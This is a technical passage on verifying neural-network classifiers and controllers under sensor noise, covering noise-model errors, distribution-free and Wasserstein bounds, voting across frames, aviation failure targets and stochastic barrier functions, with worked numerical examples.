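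The effect is this large only because failures are rare. At five standard deviations, each extra 1 percent of noise raises the failure probability by about 29 percent. A classifier that fails on 1 percent of readings is much less sensitive, and 20 percent more noise raises its failure rate to 2.6 percent.

For Gaussian noise, an estimate of the standard deviation from n independent readings has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n). With 100 readings this is 7 percent, so the estimate could easily be off by 14 percent. If the true value is 14 percent above the estimate, the failure probability is 20 times the calculated value. With 10,000 readings the standard error falls to 0.7 percent.

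### Correlation between inputs

Now suppose the standard deviation is right, but the errors in every pair of inputs have a correlation ρ (rho). Each off-diagonal cell of the covariance matrix is then ρσ² instead of zero. The variance of the score is wᵀΣw, the variance of the noise along the boundary's normal. Its diagonal cells contribute σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is 1. The other cells contribute ρσ² times the sum of all products of two different weights. If S is the sum of the weights, that second sum is S² − 1, so

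variance of the score = σ² (1 − ρ + ρS²).

With equal weights of 1/√3,072, the squared sum of the weights, S², is 3,072. A correlation of 0.01 then gives a variance of 0.01 × (0.99 + 30.72) = 0.317, or a standard deviation of 0.563. The failure probability is Φ(−0.5/0.563), about 19 percent. If the weights sum to zero, the same correlation lowers the variance slightly, from 0.01 to 0.0099, and the failure probability is 2.5 in ten million.

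A correlation of 0.01 arises when all inputs share one random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of the total noise. The classifier with equal weights multiplies this shared error by 55.4, while the independent errors mostly cancel. Franceschi and colleagues describe the general rule that the variance of the score is an average of the noise variances along the principal directions, weighted by how much of w lies along each. Here the direction in which all inputs change together has a variance of 0.317, and all others have 0.0099. A weight vector in a random direction has on average 1/3,072 of its squared length along the noisy direction, so this correlation usually does it no harm, but it adds a lot of noise to the score of a classifier that responds to overall brightness.

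Even a correlation of 0.0001 raises the failure probability 21-fold for equal weights, to 6 in a million. Detecting it by comparing two pixels would take well over 100 million readings, and the covariance matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries. But the average brightness of whole frames has a variance 31 percent higher than independence predicts, which is noticeable after about 400 frames. For a linear classifier, an engineer can skip the covariance matrix by computing w · η for recorded noise and measuring its variance.

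### How camera noise departs from the model

Real cameras violate most of the assumptions at once. Photon noise, large read-out errors, row shifts and black-level drift can occur together, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* adds motion blur, which depends on how fast an object moves.

If noise depends on brightness, the calculated failure probability can be wrong for a classifier that relies on particular pixels. Suppose the noise variance in each input is 0.02 times its brightness. In an image with an average brightness of 0.5, the average variance is 0.01, so measuring the noise over the whole image would give the assumed standard deviation of 0.1. The calculated failure probability is correct if the classifier weights all pixels equally. But if all the weight is on pixels with a brightness of 1, the variance of the score is 0.02 and the failure probability is 2 in ten thousand.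 If all the weight is on pixels with a brightness of 0.25, failures practically never happen.

Row noise, in which each row of the image receives its own random shift, is a milder form of the shared error. A row of the 32 by 32 colour image has 96 inputs, so the equal weights multiply its shift by 96/55.4, or 1.73. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.01, the 32 rows together add 32 × 1.73² × 0.0001 = 0.0096 to the variance of the score, almost doubling it. The table compares this with the other mistakes. In the last column, half of the weights in each row are negative, so shared errors cancel.

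| Actual noise | Failure probability, equal weights | Failure probability, weights that cancel in each row |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.9 in ten million | 2.9 in ten million |
| Standard deviation 0.12 | 15 in a million | 15 in a million |
| Every reading also 0.002 too low | 50 in a million | 2.9 in ten million |
| Extra row noise of 0.01 | 180 in a million | 2.9 in ten million |
| Correlation of 0.01 between all inputs | 19 percent | 2.5 in ten million |

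The offset of 0.002 is about half a grey level in a camera with 256 levels, so drift too small to see in any single pixel can multiply the failure probability by more than a hundred.

The effect of heavy tails depends on whether large errors affect inputs separately or together. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails, produces an error below −0.5 with probability 0.16 percent when scaled to a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses a single input and has a score of 0.5 therefore fails thousands of times more often than under Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. If the classifier weights all inputs equally and the image is mid-grey, one input can move the score by at most 0.018, because brightness must stay between 0 and 1. The failure probability then remains below one in a million if the heavy-tailed errors are independent.

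Averaging over inputs gives no such protection if the whole image becomes noisier at once. Suppose electrical interference triples the noise in 1 percent of readings. The overall standard deviation rises only from 0.1 to 0.104, a change that a short calibration could easily miss. But whatever its weights, the classifier fails in 4.8 percent of the disturbed readings, so its overall failure probability is about 480 in a million, 1,700 times the calculated value.

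### Knowing only the mean and the variance

One could avoid these mistakes by assuming less about the noise. If we know only the mean and the variance of the score, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the probability that it falls k or more standard deviations below its mean:

P ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

At five standard deviations this is 1/26, or 3.8 percent. To prove the bound, let Z be the drop in the score, measured in standard deviations, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive number u, (Z + u)² is at least (k + u)² whenever Z is at least k. The average of (Z + u)² is 1 + u², so Markov's inequality gives P(Z ≥ k) ≤ (1 + u²)/(k + u)². The right-hand side is smallest when u = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²).

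No better limit is possible from the mean and variance alone. Suppose the noise lowers the score by 0.5 with probability 1/26 and raises it by 0.02 otherwise. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, yet the score drops to the boundary in 3.8 percent of readings. No sensor behaves like this, but the example is consistent with the measured mean and variance.

This cautious limit is 134,000 times the Gaussian figure. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million would require the nominal input to lie about 1,000 standard deviations from the boundary, compared with 4.75 if the noise is assumed to be Gaussian. Nearly all the strength of a one-in-a-million guarantee therefore comes from what it assumes about the tail of the noise distribution.

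Independence is a more valuable assumption than the Gaussian shape, at least when the classifier uses many inputs. Suppose the errors are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and none exceeds 1, the full brightness range. Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the variance and the range, gives

P ≤ exp( −t² / (2(v + bt/3)) ).

Here t = 0.5 is the drop in the score that causes a failure, and v = 0.01 is the variance of the score. The largest change in the score that one input can cause is b, which is 0.018 when the weights are equal. The probability of failure is then at most 67 in a million for any noise distribution that meets these conditions. For a classifier that uses only one input, b is 1 and the inequality is weaker than Chebyshev's.

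Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, gives a guarantee for neural networks that holds for every distribution with a given mean and covariance matrix. The method extends the semidefinite programs of Fazlyab and colleagues, which could already use the mean and covariance, and limits conditional value at risk. This means that the average score over the worst fraction ε of readings must not be negative, which keeps the failure probability at or below ε and also limits how severe the failures can be. For a score with mean m and standard deviation s, the lowest such average over all permitted distributions is m − s√((1 − ε)/ε). In the running example, this is nonnegative only if ε is at least 1/26, which is the same Chebyshev limit as before for the linear classifier.

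The newer method improves on the earlier one by also allowing regions with flat sides. Kishida proves that the two methods give identical regions for ellipsoids. Chebyshev's inequality required a ball of radius 175 to hold 99.9 percent of the noise, but a half-space with the same guarantee needs its edge only 3.16 from the nominal input.

An experiment in the paper shows that a network's accuracy can depend on more than the mean and covariance of its inputs. It tested a 64-input classifier of handwritten digits on samples from six distributions, all intended to have the mean and covariance of real images of a 6. The network correctly classified 100 percent of the samples from the normal and uniform distributions, 98.6 percent from a lognormal distribution and 94.3 percent from a Student's t distribution. The samples vary the handwriting, so these results don't measure how often sensor noise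 around one image would cause an error.

One result also conflicts with the guarantee. With ε set to 0.2, a valid certificate rules out a negative average margin over the worst fifth of the samples, but under Student's t noise that average was −0.092. Either the network did not meet the theorem's condition on its inputs, or the samples did not have exactly the intended moments, which is common with heavy-tailed noise.

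### Uncertain marginals and uncertain dependence

An engineer may know the noise in each input fairly well but know little about how the inputs depend on each other. The distribution of a single input is called its marginal, and a copula is a function that joins marginals into a joint distribution. For two inputs, C(u, v) is the probability that the first falls in the lowest fraction u of its distribution and the second in the lowest fraction v of its own. If the inputs are independent, C(u, v) = uv.

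*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) treats both the marginals and the dependence between inputs as uncertain. It describes each marginal by a list of intervals, each with a lower and an upper limit on its probability, and the dependence by a lower and an upper limit on the copula. At the first linear layer, the method takes every combination of input intervals, then uses interval arithmetic to bound each neuron's value and the copula limits to bound the combination's probability. A ReLU maps each interval to its image and merges the ones that may contain zero. At the last layer, adding up the probabilities of the intervals that are certainly safe gives a lower bound on the safe probability, and adding up those of the intervals that may be safe gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold for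 every noise distribution that fits the description.

The two-input network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) shows how much the dependence between inputs can matter. With independent standard Gaussian inputs, it fails with probability 9.5 percent. If the two inputs are always equal, it fails when they exceed 1, which has probability 15.9 percent. If we know only the marginals, the failure probability can be anything from 2.3 to 31.7 percent, and no correct method can give a narrower range. The probability reaches the upper end if the largest values of one input always coincide with moderately large values of the other.

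The rule for combining copula limits makes the range wider still. Consider the box where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each input falls in that interval with probability 0.341, so the box cannot have a higher probability than that. The exact formula for a box is

C(0.841, 0.841) − C(0.841, 0.5) − C(0.5, 0.841) + C(0.5, 0.5),

because an input is below 1 with probability 0.841 and below 0 with probability 0.5. For the upper limit, the method inserts the largest possible value of each added term and the smallest possible value of each subtracted term. With unknown dependence this gives 0.841 − 0.341 − 0.341 + 0.5 = 0.659, nearly twice the true maximum, since no single copula takes all four extreme values.

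The amount of computation is the greater obstacle. With five inputs and ten intervals for each, every neuron in the first layer has 10⁵ combinations of intervals. If that layer has five neurons, every neuron in the second has up to 10²⁵. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and expect to need better ways of merging intervals. They leave an implementation to future work, so no experiment yet shows how tight the bounds are on a real network.

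### Searching for the worst distribution

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* defines robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer over a set of noise distributions, all confined to perturbations of limited size. The method can't search every such distribution, so it searches mixtures of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussians. It runs on standard image networks but gives no proof.

A small network produces the weight, mean and covariance of each Gaussian in a mixture. The program draws noise from the mixture at low resolution, enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation, and squeezes each value into the permitted range. It then adjusts the mixture to reduce the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score. After that, it draws new noise from the finished mixture and counts how often the classifier is still right on images it classifies correctly without noise.

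The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven Gaussians. The columns give the largest change allowed in each input.

| Noise | ±0.016 | ±0.031 | ±0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, depends on the class | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
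| Learned, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| Adversarial attack (PGD) | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

Even the noise that is the same for all images causes about ten times as many failures as uniform noise at ±0.063. The method is therefore a useful stress test, because it finds noise of permitted size that often makes the classifier fail.

The lowest value the search finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so it is not a conservative estimate in the sense a safety argument needs. A better search could always find a worse distribution, and the table proves that this search missed one. Noise that may depend on the image includes noise that ignores it, so its minimum cannot be higher, as the paper itself proves. Yet the search found a minimum of 84.17 percent for noise that may depend on the image and 73.25 percent for noise that ignores it. The conclusion that stronger dependence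 consistently gives lower values therefore does not match the measurements.

The estimate also depends on which network supplies image features to the search. For the same ResNet-18 classifier, it was 76.27 percent with features from ResNet-18 and 86.41 percent with features from the larger ResNet-50.

The learned distribution also differs from sensor noise in that it depends on the classifier's weights, because the search uses the classifier's scores to shape the noise. The search therefore acts as an adversary that must choose a noise distribution instead of a single perturbation.

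### Distributions within a given distance

A third way to define the set is to include every distribution close to the assumed one. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance. If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, it is the smallest average distance we must move the grains to turn one pile into the other.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a certificate of this kind for classifiers that add noise to each input before classifying it. Two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance t apart give any event probabilities that differ by at most 2Φ(t/(2σ)) − 1. This function of t bends downwards, so if t varies at random, the average difference is at most the value at the average t. If the input distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance of at most r, the accuracy therefore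 falls by at most

2Φ( r/(2σ) ) − 1.

The theorem applies to any network and requires only one noisy copy of each input, whereas the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues takes a vote over many noisy copies.

For a single nominal input, the sensor's Gaussian noise can replace the added noise, and the theorem then covers any further error that is independent of it. If this further error has an average length of 0.01 and σ = 0.1, it can raise the failure probability by at most 4.0 percentage points. The linear classifier comes fairly close to this limit, because rare errors can be large even when the average is small. An error of length 0.64 that points straight at the boundary and occurs in 1.6 percent of readings has the required average length and causes failures in 1.4 percent of all readings.

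Wasserstein distance gives loose guarantees for mistakes in the noise model itself. If the true standard deviation is 0.101 instead of 0.1, every noise vector is 1 percent longer, and the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians is 1 percent of the typical noise length of 5.54, or 0.055. A Wasserstein guarantee that covers this mistake must cover every distribution within 0.055 of the assumed one. In the worst of these, the readings closest to the boundary are moved across it, and the linear classifier fails 16 percent of the time. The actual failure probability at a standard deviation of 0.101 is 3.7 in ten million.

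A 20 percent error corresponds to a distance of 1.1. The set of distributions within that distance includes the assumed Gaussian shifted by 1.1 towards the decision boundary. Under that distribution the network misclassifies nearly every reading, so no guarantee remains. The 20 percent error reaches a distance of 1.1 through small changes in 3,072 directions, nearly all of them harmless, whereas the worst distribution in the set is shifted by the full 1.1 straight towards the boundary.

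The method is much better suited to errors with few parameters. Kumar and colleagues applied it to changes in the strength of the red, green and blue channels, similar to drift in a camera's colour balance. They multiplied each channel by a power of two and measured the shift by the three exponents. If the classifier randomizes these exponents with σ = 0.8, an average shift of 0.1 lowers accuracy by at most 5 points. A shift of 0.1 in one channel changes its strength by 7 percent. A variant that keeps one randomly chosen channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1 percent on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size.

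*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) shows how to carry a set of nearby distributions through a nonlinear function. The method divides the input space into regions, moves each region's probability to a single point, and applies the function to those points. It then bounds the error this introduces, which gives a set around the resulting discrete distribution that is guaranteed to contain every possible output distribution. The benchmarks include a ten-dimensional neural network model. A tighter calculation cannot improve on the 16 percent above, because that figure is already exact for the set of distributions within 0.055.

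### From a set of distributions to the worst case

As the set of allowed noise distributions grows, a probabilistic guarantee that holds for all of them gets closer to a worst-case guarantee. It becomes a worst-case guarantee over a region B once the set includes, for every perturbation in B, a distribution that always produces that perturbation (a point mass). Adding more distributions on B does not strengthen the guarantee further, because a failure probability is an average over perturbations and an average cannot exceed the largest value.

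Even much smaller sets of distributions include some that are close to an adversary. If a set fixes only the mean and variance of the score, a worst-case distribution needs at most three values, and in the running example it needed two. The distribution that reached the Chebyshev limit was in effect an adversary who can attack one reading in 26 and must compensate in the others. In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary's average perturbation length is limited. Kumar and colleagues apply their certificate to such attackers, who can concentrate their perturbations on the images that are easiest to change. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) had earlier used Wasserstein balls to guarantee performance under adversarial perturbations.

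The guarantee stays probabilistic only if the set excludes noise distributions that concentrate on the failures. One way to exclude them is to limit the density. If the true density is nowhere more than ten times the assumed density, the failure probability is at most ten times the calculated one, which gives the linear classifier a bound of 2.9 in a million. But this limit also excludes Gaussian noise with a larger standard deviation than assumed, because the ratio of the two densities grows without bound in the tails.

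Limits on measured quantities are more practical. Suppose calibration shows that the noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of at most 0.12 and a correlation of at most 0.0001 between any two inputs. With equal weights, the standard deviation of the score is then at most 0.137, and the failure probability is at most 1.3 in ten thousand. This is 470 times the original figure but still far below the Chebyshev limit, and it covers mistakes that an engineer might make in practice.

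The assumption that the noise is Gaussian still needs evidence far out in the tail. Suppose the noise follows the model except in a share τ of readings, where it can take any value. The worst-case failure probability is then (1 − τ)p + τ, where p is the probability calculated from the model. A guarantee of at most one failure in a million therefore requires evidence that fewer than one reading in a million departs from the model, which a few thousand calibration readings cannot provide.

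For 99.9 percent confidence, collecting that evidence takes about 6.9 million recorded readings without a departure, or 64 hours of recording at 30 frames per second. A tester with that many recordings of real noise can instead add each recorded error to the nominal input, run the network and count the failures. This gives the same statistical bound without a noise model. The bound holds only if the recorded errors are independent, come from the conditions in which the sensor will work, and do not depend on the scene.

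## From one noisy reading to a system in continuous use

Every guarantee so far concerns one nominal input, and computing the guarantee requires knowing that input. A system in use receives only noisy readings, each a fraction of a second after the last, and in a vehicle its outputs change what the sensor measures next.

### Certificates centred on the reading

Suppose a verifier proves that the network gives the same answer everywhere within distance r of the reading x. The nominal input x₀ lies in that region only if the noise moved the reading by no more than r. If the sensor's error has a hard limit, so that no input can be off by more than e, then x₀ lies in the box of half-width e around x. A certificate for that box proves that the network would have given the same answer without noise, though it doesn't prove that the answer is right.

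*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives an example of a property with this form. When a robot that measures distances with a laser has an obstacle straight ahead, no reading within the sensor's error may make it drive forward.

Gaussian noise is unbounded. In the running example, the reading typically lies 5.54 from x₀ and only about 0.5 from the decision boundary, so no certified ball around the reading will contain x₀. For a linear classifier, however, the reading's score differs from the nominal score only by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. A system could therefore require a score of at least 0.475 before accepting the answer "first class". If x₀ belongs to the second class, its reading passes this test with probability at most Φ(−4.75), about one in a million. But an input with a nominal score of 0.5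 fails the test in 40 percent of readings.

The one-in-a-million rate is per nominal input, not per accepted answer. If one scene in a million scores 1 and all the others score just below zero, the rule accepts about as many wrong answers as right ones. Calculating the share of accepted answers that are wrong requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs.

Recomputing the failure probability around the reading doesn't work either. The true probability at the nominal score is 2.9 in ten million. Adding simulated noise to a reading that scores 0.3 gives 1.3 in a thousand, and adding it to one that scores 0.7 gives about one in a trillion, though both readings are within two standard deviations of the nominal score. Averaged over all readings, the recomputed probability is 2 in ten thousand, which is 700 times too high, because the reading already contains noise and the simulation adds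 it again.

### The average over all inputs

A system also meets many different scenes. *Get Global Guarantees* defines "tower robustness" as the probability that the network is right when we draw an input at random and then draw a random perturbation of it. The name comes from the tower law, the version of the law of total probability for averages:

P(right) = average over inputs of P(right, given the input).

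The paper samples perturbations uniformly from a ball, but the identity holds for any noise model, so tower robustness is the network's accuracy on noisy inputs.

A few difficult inputs can dominate this average. Suppose 99.9 percent of scenes have a nominal score of 0.5 and the rest have a score of 0.1. Each reading of a difficult scene fails with probability Φ(−1), or 16 percent. The overall failure probability is then 159 in a million, more than 500 times that of a typical scene.

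To bound tower robustness, the method tests each image in a sample for whether its failure probability is at most κ (kappa), with a chance of at most α of a wrong verdict either way. If a share q of the images passes, the lower bound is

(1 − κ)(q − α) / (1 + α).

The factor 1 − κ accounts for images that should pass but may still fail in a share κ of readings, and the α terms allow for wrong verdicts. The paper's default setting is κ = α = 0.1, which limits the bound to 73.6 percent even if every image passes. A sign error in the derivation makes the published bound looser than necessary, though still valid. The correct denominator is 1 − α, which would raise the limit to 90 percent.

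The experiments compared six training methods on 10,000 test images each from a handwritten-digit dataset and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per input, training with conditional value at risk had the highest lower bound, over 90.6 percent. That figure must come from smaller values of κ and α than the defaults. Adversarial training came second with slightly over 80 percent. A higher lower bound doesn't imply a higher true value. In *PRBench*, with different networks and nearly the same noise, ordinary training classified more of the noisy images correctly than training with conditional value at risk.

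The bound is also an estimate, because q comes from a finite sample and the formula doesn't allow for sampling error. A tester who wants a stated confidence level can use the tower law directly, by drawing a new scene and new noise for every trial and counting failures. If 10,000 such trials produce no failures, the formula for failure-free tests gives an overall failure probability of at most 0.07 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. Testing more noisy copies of the same 10,000 scenes would not improve this bound, because they add no information about other scenes.

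### Adversarial distances for confident answers

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, apply the same idea to adversarial perturbations. For a random input X, let rob(X) be the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Let conf(X) be the network's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 computed from its scores. A network is approximately globally robust for a distance r and a confidence t if

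P( rob(X) < r, given that conf(X) ≥ t ) < a chosen limit.

The condition on confidence is needed because inputs next to the decision boundary are never robust. A separate program, which the paper calls an oracle, measures rob(X) and can be either a verifier or an attack.

The method draws random inputs and records two numbers for each, its distance and its confidence. The counterexamples for a given r and t fill one corner of a plot of these two numbers. If the sample is large enough, then with high probability it contains a point from every such corner that has a probability of at least ε. Any corner without a sampled point must then have a probability below ε. The required sample size is, up to a negligible term,

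N ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × ( ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2N) ).

The input dimension doesn't appear, because the proof uses only the two recorded numbers. The 2 in front of ln(2N) measures how flexible the family of corners is.

For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 989,534 inputs. Testing a single pair of r and t, fixed in advance, would take about 53,000. The larger sample covers all pairs at once, so the user may choose r after seeing the data. For any confidence t, the program looks up the smallest distance among sampled inputs with at least that confidence, which gives a distance for each new reading without running a verifier on it.

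The guarantee for confident answers is weaker than ε alone would imply, because the probability of a corner must be divided by the share of inputs that are at least that confident to get the probability among those inputs. Blohm and colleagues allowed this share to be as low as 1 percent, so their guarantee is that fewer than 1 percent of the inputs with at least that confidence have a smaller distance than stated.

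The guarantee also assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive. If the two distributions differ, the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ), where Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If Λ is 0.001, the limit rises from 1 percent to 12 percent. If Λ is 0.005, the limit exceeds 100 percent and the guarantee is empty.

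Results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of the 19 exceptions to two groups of runs where the sample may not have matched the test images. Without those groups, they count 5 exceptions in 180 runs, or 2.8 percent, compared with an intended 1 percent. But any mismatch would be part of the method as they used it, because they produced the sample by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. For CIFAR-10, the sample was nearly a million noisy copies of 10,000 images, so the inputs were not independent.

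The strength of the guarantee also depends on the oracle. A verifier proves the distances, but with the PGD attack, which made the larger networks feasible, the guarantee covers only what that attack can find. Neither version gives a failure probability under sensor noise, because the distances concern changes to a reading that already contains the noise.

### Thirty readings a second

A camera that takes 30 readings a second takes 2.6 million a day. With a failure probability of 2.9 in ten million per reading, the linear classifier makes 0.74 errors a day on average. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, the chance of at least one error in a day is 1 − e^(−0.74), or 52 percent.

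The average of 0.74 holds whether or not the errors are independent, but the 52 percent assumes independence. If the whole error stayed the same all day, only 2.9 cameras in ten million would fail on a given day, but each of those would get all 2.6 million of its readings wrong. A system that can ignore one bad frame may not be able to handle a full day of them.

A common remedy is to take the majority answer of the last three readings. If each reading is wrong independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which here is 2.5 in ten trillion. Now suppose the errors are not independent because part of the noise is the same in all three readings, while the total standard deviation of the score stays at 0.1.

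| Share of the noise variance common to all three readings | Probability of a wrong vote | Wrong votes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 in ten trillion | 0.000000027 |
| Half | 2.4 in a billion | 0.00026 |
| 90 percent | 1.3 in ten million | 0.015 |
| All | 2.9 in ten million | 0.031 |

If half the variance persists, the vote is wrong about ten thousand times as often as it would be with independent errors. If 90 percent persists, voting only halves the error rate.

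Voting can reduce errors less than expected even when the noise is independent across readings, because all the readings are of the same scene. In the difficult scenes with a score of 0.1, 16 percent of readings and 7 percent of votes are wrong. These scenes cause nearly all the errors, so voting lowers the overall error rate only from 159 to 67 in a million.

### An aviation target

The usual aviation benchmark for such rates is one in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, engineers derived this figure by setting a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together and assuming about 100 such conditions.

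The linear classifier's 0.031 errors per hour are 31 million times the target. Voting with fully independent errors comes within a factor of 27 of it. A majority of five independent readings would meet the target easily, and so would a single reading with a nominal score of 0.77 instead of 0.5. The target applies to the dangerous condition that wrong answers lead to, not to each wrong answer, so a system that tolerates isolated errors may be able to use a classifier with a much higher error rate.

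Regulators don't accept multiplying small failure probabilities together without evidence that the failures are independent. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told engineers to assume further failures after the first unless they could show that the combination was "extremely improbable". Its successor, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), covers single failures and failures with a common cause separately. For a voting classifier, the manufacturer would have to show how much of the sensor's error persists between frames.

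The same document also covers cases where nobody can establish the probabilities. Too many factors can lead to an emergency evacuation for anyone to calculate its probability, so the FAA exempts evacuation equipment from the general requirement and asks instead for particular design features or reliability demonstrations. A sensor whose noise distribution is unknown in the tail poses a similar problem.

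### When the output changes the next input

In a control loop, the network's output moves the system, and the sensor then measures the new position. Noise in one reading therefore affects later nominal inputs. Marzari and colleagues warn that a controller can be robust at every step and still fail because errors build up over time.

How fast errors build up depends on the loop. Suppose a vehicle works out its position by adding up 30 speed readings a second, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres per second. After an hour, the standard deviation of its position error is about 1.1 metres. A constant offset of 0.01 metres per second would put it 36 metres off over the same hour.

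In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues show that noise can change a controller's decisions. Their network parks a simulated car using 61 laser distances. It makes five decisions a second, each based on the last five frames, so an error in one frame affects five decisions in a row. The researchers took three moments from successful parking runs and checked 1,000 noisy versions for each noise setting. Without noise, the network never chose the actions they had defined as dangerous. In one test with Gaussian noise, it accelerated hard to the left between two parked cars in 11 percent of cases. As the noise grew further, the car increasingly stood still, which is safer but leaves the parking unfinished.

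Bellotti and colleagues used a formal verifier, but without input ranges, so the 11 percent is a sampled failure rate. It is also the rate for a single decision, not the probability that a whole manoeuvre ends in a collision.

### Bounding the probability of leaving a safe set

Stochastic barrier functions give such a probability. A small example shows how they work. A vehicle should stay within 0.3 metres of a line, and x is its position to one side of the line. Thirty times a second, a sensor reports x + η, where η is independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A network with two ReLUs turns the reading y into the correction ½ReLU(−y) − ½ReLU(y), which equals −y/2. The next position is

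x′ = x − (x + η)/2 = x/2 − η/2.

Each error stays in the position but halves at every step. The standard deviation of the position therefore settles at 0.1/√3, or 0.058 metres.

A barrier function B assigns a number to every position. It is never negative, it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and from any safe position its average value rises by at most c in one step. Then

P( leaving the safe set within N steps ) ≤ B(start) + cN.

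This extends Markov's inequality from a single point in time to a whole path. If B starts near zero and rises slowly on average, it is unlikely to reach 1.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. If B is x²/0.09, it equals 1 at the edge of the safe set and rises by at most 0.028 per step, so the bound exceeds 100 percent after 1.2 seconds. If B is the much steeper function exp(135(x² − 0.09)), it rises by at most 5.8 in a million per step. For a vehicle that starts on the line, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a minute is then 1.05 percent. The true probability is below 0.04 percent.

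Researchers usually use a program to search for the barrier. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) used a degree-14 polynomial as the barrier for a nonlinear system with noise in its motion. The bound held against 5,000 simulated runs for noise levels from 0.5 to 1.5. In a second task, the program searched for a controller that would lower the bound on the failure probability to 10 percent, which is far from the aviation target.

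*Safety Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Control Systems with Wireless Communication Networks* (2023) covers measurement noise, noise in the motion, and lost or delayed messages. Its test system is an electric power steering motor whose current must stay in a safe range for a limited time.

Neural networks make the search harder because the average of B after one step depends on the network's output for every possible noisy reading. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) trains a second network to serve as the barrier. Its tool, UniQQ, first tries to prove that the system is safe with probability 1. If that fails, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety. The researchers demonstrated UniQQ on four standard control problems.

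In the vehicle example, one reading measures the whole state. Often a reading measures only part of it, and the controller has to estimate the state from many noisy measurements. Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, define the barrier condition in terms of a belief, a probability distribution over the true state that each measurement updates. Using a belief also deals with the unknown nominal input, provided the initial belief and the noise model are correct. They tested the method in simulation.

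With a safe set wide enough to let the vehicle stray 0.49 metres from the line, the exponential barrier limits the probability of leaving the set within an hour to about one in a billion. But this bound assumes that the noise is Gaussian far out in the tail and independent between readings. A constant sensor offset of 0.1 metres would make the vehicle settle 0.1 metres from the line, and the bound would no longer hold.

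*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out that the usual definition of a barrier also implicitly assumes that the state never leaves the region under study. Unbounded noise can violate this assumption if the region is bounded. The exponential barrier avoids this problem because it is defined for every position.

### The same loop in the worst case

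*Closing the Loop* (2026) sets up a worst-case analysis of a control loop by specifying its possible starting states, the permitted disturbances, the unsafe states at each step and a time horizon. The usual approach, forward analysis, computes step by step all the states the system could reach. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which starts from a set of final states and computes the states that lead to them.

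Assume that none of the vehicle's readings is off by more than 0.3 metres. If x is also within 0.3 metres of the line, then so is x/2 − η/2. The vehicle therefore stays in the safe set forever, whatever the errors are and however they depend on each other. This guarantee covers a constant offset within the limit, so on this point the worst-case proof is stronger than the barrier.

A verifier that uses plain interval arithmetic fails to find this proof because it treats the correction as independent of x. For a vehicle that starts on the line, the computed range is ±0.15 metres after one step and ±0.375 metres after two, which extends outside the safe set. Marzari and colleagues describe how the sets computed by more advanced methods also become more pessimistic as the time horizon grows.

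The larger difficulty is the assumption that the noise never exceeds 0.3 metres. Gaussian noise exceeds this limit, which is three standard deviations, about once every 12 seconds. The probability that every reading in a minute stays within it is 0.8 percent, so the proof covers almost no minute of driving. To cover 99 percent of minutes, the noise limit has to be 0.454 metres, and the vehicle's proven range then grows to 0.454 metres as well. The barrier proves nearly the same probability for a range of 0.3 metres, because it accounts for the fact that large errors rarely follow one another in the same direction. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues more generally that hard limits are rarely known in practice and lead to overly cautious controllers.

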